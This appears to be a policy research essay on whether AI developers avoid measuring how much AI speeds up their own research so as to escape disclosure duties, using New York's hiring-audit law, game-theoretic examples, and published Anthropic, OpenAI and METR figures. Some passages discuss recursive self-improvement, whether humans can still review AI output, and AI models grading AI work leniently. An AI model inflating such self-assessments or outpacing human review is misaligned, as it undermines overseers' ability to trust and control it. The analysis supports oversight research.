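Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for race and gender bias, and to publish the results. Employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool. Because the law requires measurement, a covered employer can't comply by staying ignorant.

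The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure. But a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use the figure to pursue the employer under discrimination law.

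For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The law leaves employers to judge whether it covers them. It applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose two employers lease the same software. One gives its score 50% of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and the other gives it 40% and the recruiter's opinion 45%. Only the first has to commission an audit. The second could have chosen its weights to avoid one, and nobody outside the company would know the weights.

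Wright and colleagues therefore refused to call the other 373 employers non-compliant. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether a missing report breaks the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that its software fell outside it. It might still be looking for an auditor, since the auditing business was new, or have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. It might also have done the audit and withheld the result. Withholding a completed audit is concealment, whereas arranging a hiring process to avoid an audit is strategic ignorance. The study can't determine how many employers were in each group.

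The high published ratios suggest that some employers hid bad results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that other work had found many hiring tools below the 0.8 mark, so Wright and colleagues reasoned that employers were more likely to post good audits than bad ones. They thought a company's lawyers might advise that breaking the law was less risky than giving evidence to people who could sue. Employers may also have dropped or repaired the worst tools before publishing, which would be a success for the law.

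The penalties gave employers little reason to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. If an employer thought it had a 5% chance of paying that much, not publishing would cost it about $27,000 on average, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. The real chance was probably lower, because the city relied on complaints and had no special powers to investigate. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their paper, and rejected applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know the employer used.

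In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which mentions problems with how the city handled complaints and inaccurate checks on employers. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints about AI hiring tools in the law's first two years.

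This is evidence that a poorly enforced mandate produces few published audits. It is weaker evidence that the mandate made employers investigate less. Nobody knows how many employers audited their software before 2023, and the number was probably small. Most employers also lease their tools from vendors, who hold much of the data an audit needs.

### How closely do these cases resemble research speedup?

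In New York, the consequences of a bad audit figure came from discrimination law, not from the law that required the audit. Something similar could happen with research speedup. California's law requires little more than a summary to a state office, but a written figure could reach the public through a leak or a lawsuit, or lead another regulator to act. Even if legislators attached no penalties to speedup reporting, developers would still have some reason to avoid it.

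An auditor with the right records can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio in minutes. AI speedup is harder to define, and estimating it requires knowing how fast the research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. An AI developer therefore has a better excuse for having no figure than a New York employer does. But agreeing on a method wouldn't be enough to ensure that developers produce figures, because New York had a method and still got only 18 audits from 391 employers.

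A speedup rule could avoid New York's problem of scope more easily. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and California identifies them by computing power and revenue, which a company can't change by rewriting its procedures. A regulator could list the companies it expected to report a figure. Those companies might still have discretion over what to count. For example, they might leave out the work of generating training data, where AI may have helped most.

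Outsiders can detect some of these harms without the company's help. Stolen data turns up for sale, and hackers who want a ransom announce themselves. Parents and doctors see some of the harm to children, though they can't easily show that social media caused it. Bias in hiring is harder to see, since each applicant knows only that she was rejected. Research speedup is harder still to see, because it has no immediate victim to complain.

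The companies that tested their own security did so because they could use the results, even though a court might later make them hand the results over. New York employers had much less use for a bias audit, particularly if they leased the software and couldn't change it. AI developers would have a similar reason to measure speedup if they found the figure as useful as companies find security tests.

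## Is a high speedup good or bad news for a developer?

The developer in the earlier example lost 100 by reporting a high speedup and nothing by reporting a low one. Those numbers suit a toxic chemical, since nobody is pleased to learn that a product is dangerous, but people may react to a high speedup in different ways. Investors may welcome it as a sign that the company will stay ahead, and recruits may want to work where the tools are best. Regulators and the public may fear that the technology is moving too fast to control, and rivals may learn something useful. Whether a developer wants to measure its speedup depends on which audience matters most to it, and sometimes it has more to fear from a low figure than from a high one.

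### Which measurements companies would share

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 things that companies could track, and judged how sensitive each would be to share. The closest to research speedup is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, which Davidson also wanted to use. They expect leading companies to advertise a large fall to customers and recruits, and lagging companies to hesitate to share theirs because it would show that they are behind. They expect the same of scores on AI research tasks, where companies might leave out weak results.

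Experiments that compare people working with AI, people alone and AI alone can embarrass a company either way. If people with AI do much better than AI alone, the company's marketing of its AI agents looks exaggerated. If AI alone does best, the public may worry about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.

Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as low in sensitivity, because the answers are subjective and reveal little to rivals. They rate a breakdown of how a company uses its computing power as highly sensitive, because it would reveal both the company's resources and how productive its research is. If they are right, companies will most readily publish staff surveys, which can greatly overstate speedup.

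The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment and didn't test them on companies. They also warn that fear of government intervention could lead companies to understate how much research they have automated. The researchers therefore expect companies to boast to some audiences and play down the same facts to others.

### Adding investors to the example

Suppose a high figure costs the developer 100 in safeguards and delays but brings in 60 because confident investors supply money more cheaply. The net cost is then 40, so a 40% chance of a high figure has an expected cost of 16. Measuring is worth 20 − 16 = 4, so the developer measures despite the duty to report. It would measure whenever the chance of a high figure was below 50%, compared with 20% without the investors.

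Now suppose the developer has also told investors that AI is transforming its research. A low figure would contradict this, for a loss of 50. The chance of a low figure is 60%, so this adds an expected loss of 30, and measuring is worth 20 − 16 − 30 = −26. The developer again prefers not to measure, but now mostly because it fears a low figure. Even if it were certain of a high figure, measuring would be worth 20 − 40 = −20.

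| Who reacts to the reported figure | Effect of a high figure (40% chance) | Effect of a low figure (60% chance) | Value of measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators only | −100 | 0 | −20 |
| Regulators, and investors who reward a high figure | −40 | 0 | 4 |
| Regulators, and investors who also punish a low figure by 50 | −40 | −50 | −26 |
| Regulators, and investors who also punish a low figure by 40 | −40 | −40 | −20 |

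In the last row, investors judge the odds correctly, so the share price already reflects the 40% chance that the speedup is high. A high figure adds 60 and a low one subtracts 40, but the low one is more likely, so the two effects cancel out on average. Measuring is therefore worth −20, the same as it would be without investors.

Investors thus give a developer a reason to measure and publish its speedup only if its engineers see more progress than the market expects. A developer that has oversold its progress has a reason to avoid the study, even though its low figure would be as useful as a high one to a regulator trying to judge how fast the industry is moving.

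With no duty to report, the developer would measure in all four cases, because it could keep an unwelcome figure to itself.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report some sensitive measurements to governments in confidence. In the example, this would remove the investors' reaction but not the regulator's, so measuring would be worth −20 in every row. The developer that has oversold itself would be slightly better off, but the developer that expected a reward from investors would stop measuring. It could publish a high figure voluntarily and collect the 60, though investors might then learn to treat silence as a sign of a low figure.

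Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could collect industry-wide totals. If the regulator saw only an average, no developer's figure could trigger safeguards at that company, and measuring would again be worth 20. But the regulator wouldn't know which developer was moving fastest.

Reporting could also help rivals. They would learn little from a bare figure of 2x except that the effort is worthwhile, but the evidence behind it could show them how to catch up. If reporting a high figure also lost the developer 10 in competitive advantage, the gain of 4 in the second row would fall to zero. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was published with most of its key evidence removed, and the stated reason was that the evidence could help rivals. Fear of rivals gives a developer a reason to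 withhold evidence, but it discourages measurement only if the developer expects to have to hand the evidence over.

### Claims made without a measurement

Companies also make claims about their speed when nobody has measured it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies when such claims are believable. In its model, a speaker knows which of two things is true and talks to two listeners, who each then choose what to do. Making a claim takes no money or effort, and nobody can check it.

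Suppose a developer knows whether its speedup is high. It gains 60 if investors believe the speedup is high and loses 100 if regulators do. Whatever the truth, it would privately tell investors that the speedup is high and regulators that it is low, so both would ignore its claims. In public it would always claim a low speedup, because the loss of 100 is larger than the gain of 60, so nobody would learn anything.

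Now suppose investors soon discover that a claim of high speedup is false, because the promised models don't arrive. Convincing them that the speedup is high is worth 120 to a developer with a high speedup but only 60 to one with a low speedup. In public, the fast developer gains 20 by telling the truth, and the slow one would lose 40 by pretending to be fast. So both are honest in public, although they would lie to either audience in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is profitable and its labour union to think it isn't.

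A second audience can also prevent honest communication. Suppose a slow developer would rather not mislead its investors, because it will need their trust later. In private, both slow and fast developers would then tell investors the truth, and investors could believe them. With regulators listening, the fast developer would claim to be slow to avoid losing 100, and investors could no longer believe what they heard. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. A stock-market listing can have this effect, because American securities rules generally stop a listed company from giving important news to selected investors first.

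Farrell and Gibbons also describe a speaker who does best by revealing nothing. A boss has two candidates for a promotion, and each will stay with the firm as long as she thinks she has a fair chance. If the boss tells them who will get it, the other one will leave, so he says nothing and both stay. A developer without a speedup figure could be in the same position. Investors might see its models improving and assume that its speedup was high, while regulators left it alone for lack of evidence.

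In that case the developer already gets the gain of 60 from investors without measuring. A high figure would only add the loss of 100 from regulators, and a low one would lose it the 60. Measuring would be worth 20 − 40 − 36 = −56, which is worse than any row of the table. The boss already knows who will be promoted and can decline to tell, but a developer under a disclosure duty has to report any figure it has. Its only lawful way to keep both investors and regulators happy is not to find out.

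The model describes interviews and essays better than it describes measured figures, which outsiders can sometimes check, or share prospectuses, where a false statement can lead to a lawsuit. Its main idea has some experimental support. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov's laboratory test of the game, found clear evidence that adding a second listener changed communication between the speaker and the first listener.

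### Stock-market listings

Anthropic joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026, two weeks after METR reported that the company's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. It raised $81.3 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The shares closed 17% above the offer price although the wider market fell that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). So a published speedup of about 2x didn't deter investors. Whether it attracted them is much less clear, since Moran also reports that revenue had reached $33.2 billion in nine months, up from $2.5 billion in the same period a year earlier.

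Anthropic's prospectus could reasonably lead a shareholder to see a high speedup as both an asset and a danger. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the prospectus as claiming that AI that improves itself is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus also warned that new models could arrive too fast for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

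A stock market listing should encourage a company to measure and publish its speedup if it expects a higher figure than the market does. It should discourage a company that has already promised more than it can show, because shareholders may sue over claims that turn out to be false. It may also lead companies to avoid stating a figure, so that they can't be wrong about it.

Anthropic's case doesn't settle whether stock market listings have this effect. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that the company invited METR in as it prepared to list its shares. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the process began earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating. Both could be true. Comparing Anthropic with developers that have no plans to sell shares would be more informative.

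### The campaign to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together so that safety research could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

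A company that wants the industry to slow down can use a high figure as evidence. It may also lose less from the rules that follow. Suppose a high figure means a loss of 100 for the developer, 60 of it from falling behind competitors. If the rules bound every developer, the loss would fall to 40, and measuring would be worth 4 even if investors didn't react. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as committing Anthropic to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, which fits this reasoning.

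The campaign is therefore a reason to expect its supporters to measure and publish high figures, and companies opposed to new rules to avoid giving their critics the same evidence. But measuring is also risky for a supporter, because a speedup of 1.1x would make its warnings look exaggerated and one of 3x would lead people to ask why it hadn't already slowed down. Amodei promised on the day of the listing to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so Anthropic is more exposed to that question than a company that made no such promise.

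### Possible limits and lawsuits

METR's finding alarmed people who already worried about AI. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had led many to expect self-improving AI sooner, and he mentioned stopping the AI companies as one possible response. If governments took up that idea, a high figure could cost a developer far more than 100. For now the threat is weaker in the United States, where the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In the example, with no investors involved, the developer measures its speedup as long as a high figure costs it less than 50.

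If companies expect limits that depend on their own speedup figures, those closest to the limit should be the most reluctant to measure. But one company's figure can also change what outsiders assume about the others. Once Anthropic's speedup was public, a regulator could reasonably guess that rivals with similar models and tools had a similar one. A rival that had measured nothing could no longer count on avoiding limits, and if its speedup was much lower, it would have a reason to prove it. Investors would also see that the speedup was low, so the rival would publish only if avoiding the limits mattered more to it than keeping their confidence.

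Developers may also avoid measuring for fear of lawsuits, just as many companies hit by data breaches avoided written reports. Moran mentions that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Such plaintiffs could use an internal speedup estimate as evidence of what managers knew.

### Planning chips and staff

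A developer can also benefit from its speedup figure without showing it to anyone. In the ten-week example, AI cut coding to one week but left four weeks of waiting for chips. Buying enough chips to halve the wait would shorten the cycle from five weeks to three, while hiring enough engineers to halve the coding time would shorten it only to four and a half. Without measuring this, a company might go by its engineers' enthusiasm and hire more of them instead of buying chips.

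For that decision, a company needs to know where the time goes, which it can learn without estimating how fast it would have moved without AI. The speedup itself matters more for longer-term plans. If a company expects its next model in six months instead of twelve, it may need to book chips earlier, hire more people to test models and avoid long contracts for equipment that will soon be out of date. Chan and colleagues also say that companies need data on automation to judge whether people can still review what AI produces, and whether to spend more on safety research.

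According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power over contracts running into 2029. If knowing its speedup improved that decision by 0.1%, the knowledge would be worth about $120 million. The developer that was 90% sure of a high speedup would measure it despite the duty to report if the knowledge were worth only $95 million.

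A high figure also costs a larger company more. Anthropic earned about $3.7 billion a month in the first nine months of 2026, so a safeguard that delayed a new model by a month and lost 5% of that month's revenue would cost about $180 million. With these larger numbers and no reaction from investors, measuring would be worth 120 − 5 − 72 = $43 million to a developer with a 40% chance of a high figure. At a 90% chance, it would be worth 120 − 5 − 162 = −$47 million, so the company most likely to have a high speedup would still rather not measure it.

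If companies measure speedup because it helps them plan, those with the largest chip contracts will measure most carefully, but planning gives them no reason to publish the results. A company that measured only for planning would have an accurate figure on file and, if the law required a report, would have to choose whether to disclose or conceal it.

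## What do developers measure and publish now?

Almost everything the public knows about AI's effect on AI research comes from what companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues called these releases "patchy" in January 2026. In October, in the RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) still found no systematic reporting by leading AI companies or hardware vendors of the share of research that AI does, the computing power that goes to experiments AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI had published a good deal by then, but mostly about automation or productivity rather than speedup.

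### Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. Its most quoted figure, a measure of output, is that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. For automation, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of that code by May.

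Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. According to METR (2026), fewer than 20 people answered the surveys that accompanied Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 answered a later Slack poll for Claude Mythos Preview.

Unusually, Anthropic has also made statements about how much AI speeds up its research, because its safety policy imposes duties if the pace of that research doubles. In April 2026 it wrote that the speedup from AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling, but it didn't publish how it reached that conclusion. By September its estimate was at least 1.5x, according to Mowshowitz.

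That month Anthropic also published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company drew on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work.

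In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the same figures. Business Today reported that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method for measuring this and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A lenient grader could inflate the percentages, but if it graded February and August the same way, leniency alone wouldn't produce a rise from under 1% to 26%.

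The index measures AI R&D automation, which could rise a lot while the work speeds up only a little. Suppose an engineer gives an agent a job that would have taken her eight hours. The agent finishes in two hours, and she spends another five checking its work. The job counts as AL4 but takes seven hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.14x.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which metrics like these would trigger limits. Anthropic could therefore report an index of 26% or 60% without taking on any duties, whereas a speedup above 2x would create some. A company that wanted to look open at little risk would publish the index. But Anthropic also gave METR access to internal data for an outside assessment of its speedup, which a company trying to avoid that figure would be unlikely to do.

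### OpenAI

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with some independence. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

In OpenAI's research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday that people put in. That is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* observed that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Failed runs add as much to the total as successful runs of the same length.

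OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a lot, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from AI. Several teams had held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

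These metrics all measure automation or activity. OpenAI gave no speedup figure and warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the metrics, because the tasks AI does worst become the bottleneck. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of its agents' output.

OpenAI also wrote that it and other companies should be "required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. A company avoiding measurement would be unlikely to ask for this. But OpenAI could probably satisfy a loosely worded requirement with the same activity figures, which leave out the quantity most likely to lead to limits.

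### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it, as Bodkin and colleagues note. The figure measures automation across the whole company, most of which doesn't do AI research.

When Bodkin and colleagues compare what companies report about automated research, they describe only Anthropic's and OpenAI's metrics. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek may still have published something, but RAND's finding implies that whatever they have released falls short of systematic reporting. It is therefore unclear whether these companies measure their speedup. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI says little about them, because companies that publish a lot are probably not typical.

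### A survey of 349 technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked separately about speed and value, which surveys often confuse. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful a person's work has become to themselves, their team or their managers. One of the three value questions asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

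The median answer was 3x for speed and, depending on the question, between 1.4x and 2x for value. METR had expected this gap, because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard for her data in an hour, when it would have taken her 20 hours by hand. That task went 20 times faster, but if her project didn't need a dashboard, it is hardly any further along.

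On one of the value questions, respondents estimated that their gain had been 1.3x a year earlier and would be 2.5x by March 2027. These figures are recollections and forecasts, and the sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many other respondents were contacts of its staff. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see some of the finished work for two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in an earlier METR trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

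The survey measured self-reported productivity gains, mostly outside the leading AI companies, so we can't infer any developer's speedup from it. Personal output can also rise much more than the company's pace, as in the ten-week example. At Anthropic, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while METR estimated that benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before (The Indian Express).

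METR describes surveys as cheap and straightforward to run inside major AI companies. It suggests putting the questions to managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff, and offers to help any company that wants to try. A developer could reasonably say that it can't measure its speedup exactly, but a claim that it can't even survey its staff would be much less convincing.

### Estimating speedup from outside

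Outsiders can sometimes estimate what a company hasn't published. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to use the eightfold rise in code to estimate Anthropic's speedup. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed.

His first step was to estimate how much more each researcher produces. He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and that AI hadn't helped with the other half at all. He then used the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard way for economists to combine inputs:

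researcher output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa varied how much it makes up for, and the estimate stayed between 2.75x and 2.91x. If extra code is worth little, researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, about 23 times faster in one of his cases, which would free a lot of their time for other work. If extra code is worth a lot, they would spend more of their hours coding, so a gain of about five times per hour would be enough to explain the eightfold rise.

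Kwa then converted the gain per researcher into a speedup for the whole company. The speedup is smaller than the gain because research also needs computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. He used an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, that progress rises with research labour to the power of 0.55. A gain of 2.83x per researcher then gives a company speedup of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77x. For the company to reach 2x, each researcher would have to produce about 3.5 times as much.

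Some of the other assumptions affect the result much more. The table shows the results of the same two formulas with one assumption changed at a time. For example, AI may write longer code for the same job. An earlier METR trial suggested a factor of about 1.83, though Kwa calls that estimate sketchy.

| Assumption | Output per researcher | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's main case | 2.83x | 1.77x |
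| AI's code is 1.83 times as long for the same job | 2.09x | 1.50x |
| Coding used to take 30% of researchers' time | 1.87x | 1.41x |
| Coding used to take 70% of researchers' time | 4.29x | 2.23x |
| AI also makes the other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.22x | 1.90x |

Kwa lists other ways the code figure could mislead. Researchers may be writing code that is barely useful, or writing more code because it has become fun. His central estimate for output per researcher is therefore a little lower, at about 2.5x. Anthropic could settle several of these questions from its own records, for instance by checking what share of their time researchers used to spend coding.

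An estimate like this makes ignorance less useful to a developer. In the earlier example, a developer with a 40% chance of a high speedup loses 20 by measuring under a disclosure duty, and nothing by not measuring. But if the regulator can recognise half of all high speedups from partial data, and then requires the same safeguards, which cost 100, not measuring also costs the developer 20 on average (0.4 × 0.5 × 100). If the regulator recognises more than half, the developer does better to measure. A developer with a 90% chance of a high speedup loses 70 by measuring, so it would prefer to measure only if the regulator recognised more than about 78% of high speedups.

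Kwa's method isn't accurate enough to determine whether a company's speedup is just above or just below 2x, since reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.4x to 2.2x. It would work much better for a company with a 5x speedup. Not measuring therefore protects a developer most when its speedup is close to the threshold, and less as the speedup grows.

The method also depends on a figure that Anthropic volunteered. A developer that wanted to claim plausibly that it didn't know how much AI speeds up its research could stop publishing how much code its staff write. Outsiders would then have to judge by its products, which can be misleading. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had barely changed apart from one jump, and that the acceleration became clear only once METR included unreleased models.

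### Ignorance, difficulty or secrecy?

The table sets three possible explanations side by side for each of the main gaps.

| What is missing | Strategic ignorance | Difficulty of measurement | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speedup figure from OpenAI | A high figure could strengthen the case for limits | Nobody can observe the pace without AI, and OpenAI's computing power grew at the same time | OpenAI may have an internal estimate that it doesn't want rivals to see |
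| Anthropic's method for its April speedup statement | A loose method makes it easier to stay below 2x | Methods were new and staff surveys were small | The method could reveal how its research works |
| Computing power spent on AI-directed experiments | A large share could alarm regulators | Companies already track computing power closely | Rivals could learn how a company divides its resources |
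| Share of improvements that come from AI's ideas | A large share would suggest that people are losing control | People and AI often develop an idea together | The answer could show rivals which ideas worked |

Secrecy best explains why figures on computing power are missing. OpenAI reported that when it restricted its newest model in August, the computing power for that class of model fell by 59.2% in a week, and that a rise in computing power for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Anthropic reported that safety work took about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research during one week in July. To calculate that percentage, it must have estimated the total, which is close to the figure that RAND found nobody reports. These companies seem to have the information, and Chan and colleagues had predicted that they would be reluctant to share it.

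The difficulty of measurement better explains why figures on ideas are missing. If a researcher suggests a direction, an agent proposes ten experiments and a colleague notices that the seventh result is odd, it is hard to say whose idea the improvement was. It is least clear why figures on speedup itself are missing, because all three explanations are plausible and a company may have more than one motive.

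A regulator could learn more by making companies different offers, such as to look at their figures in private. A company that was only protecting secrets from rivals should accept, and Anthropic has behaved this way to some extent. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), Anthropic let METR read five passages omitted from the public version of its risk report and answered more than two dozen questions. A company can have secrets to protect and also find the speedup hard to measure. After METR's later assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was "hard to say exactly" how much AI was speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat).

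The regulator could also offer to pay for a study and supply the method. A company that had found measurement too difficult should welcome this, and would probably have evidence of failed attempts, such as abandoned designs and odd results. In February, for example, METR (2026) judged the data from one of its own trials unreliable, largely because many software developers refused to work without AI. A company that had never tried would have much less evidence for its claim that measurement was impossible.

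If a company turned down both offers, the regulator could promise that the first year's figure would trigger no safeguards. If the company agreed to measure only after that promise, this would show that the prospect of safeguards had deterred it. This is the most direct test of strategic ignorance, but a company might still refuse for fear of leaks or lawsuits, which the regulator can't rule out.

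The timing of companies' publications is some evidence against strategic ignorance. Anthropic and OpenAI published their most detailed figures after California's reporting clause took effect in January 2026. But the clause barely covers speedup, so they had little to fear from it. A stronger test would be whether they keep publishing once a law attaches burdensome duties to the speedup figure. Comparing them with developers that no reporting law covers would also help. If those developers measure just as little, the law probably isn't the reason.

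None of the material from Anthropic, OpenAI, METR or RAND described above contains a document or testimony showing that a developer declined to measure its speedup because it would have to report the result. Strategic ignorance about research speedup is therefore still a prediction from economic models and from other industries. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that no developer has done this, and it is weaker evidence about developers that have published little. Such evidence may also surface only later, as when Merck's slide about the Vioxx trial became public four years after the meeting and messages from Meta's lawyers came out in a lawsuit. California's clause had been in force for less than a year by November 2026, and a developer that dropped a study because of it might not have had to explain why to anyone outside the company.

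## What happened when Anthropic tied duties to a measured speedup?

No law yet imposes burdensome duties on AI developers for a high research speedup, but Anthropic has imposed some on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promises safeguards as its models become more capable, includes a speedup threshold of about 2x. This is a weaker test of strategic ignorance than a law would be, because Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it. But only Anthropic had the data to show whether it had crossed the threshold, and crossing it would bring extra work and awkward questions. If the economic models apply here, we would expect Anthropic to have measured its speedup less carefully as it neared the threshold.

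### The threshold and what it triggers

In October 2024, Anthropic defined the threshold as a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in the computing power behind the best model, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that effective scaling had been about 35-fold a year from early 2018 to early 2024. A roughly thousandfold increase in one year, equal to two years of progress at that rate (35 × 35), would cross the threshold.

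*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions in the wording that took effect in July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and hasn't seen the parts that Anthropic removed.

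Doubling the fastest sustained rate of progress is harder than doubling the average rate. Suppose a company's benchmark scores rose by 10 points a year on average before AI helped much, and by 12 points a year in the fastest stretch. If they now rise by 19 points a year, progress is 1.9 times as fast as the average but only 1.58 times as fast as the fastest stretch. The rest of the wording makes the line easier to cross, because Anthropic crosses it as soon as it expects the doubling, and a plausible case that AI is the cause is enough. A company that applied this wording honestly would probably cross the line before it was sure that AI had doubled its rate of progress.

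In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and changed the consequences of measuring a high speedup. Earlier versions committed it to stop training or releasing a model that had crossed a threshold until it had the matching safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised roadmaps for its safety work and regular public risk reports instead. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), by the time Anthropic reaches a 2x speedup, it plans to have taken specific steps to monitor its own AI development and make its models harder to steal. Those steps would probably be much less of a burden than the pause that Davidson proposed at the same level.

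The developer in the earlier example had a 40% chance of a high speedup and lost 100 by reporting one, so measuring was worth 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −20. If it could cut that loss to 30 by rewriting the rule, measuring would be worth 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 8. Anthropic softened the consequences of a high figure, which weakened its reason not to measure but also reduced the protection that a high figure would give the public.

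### The February report and its staff survey

In its first risk report under the new policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the evidence didn't support it.

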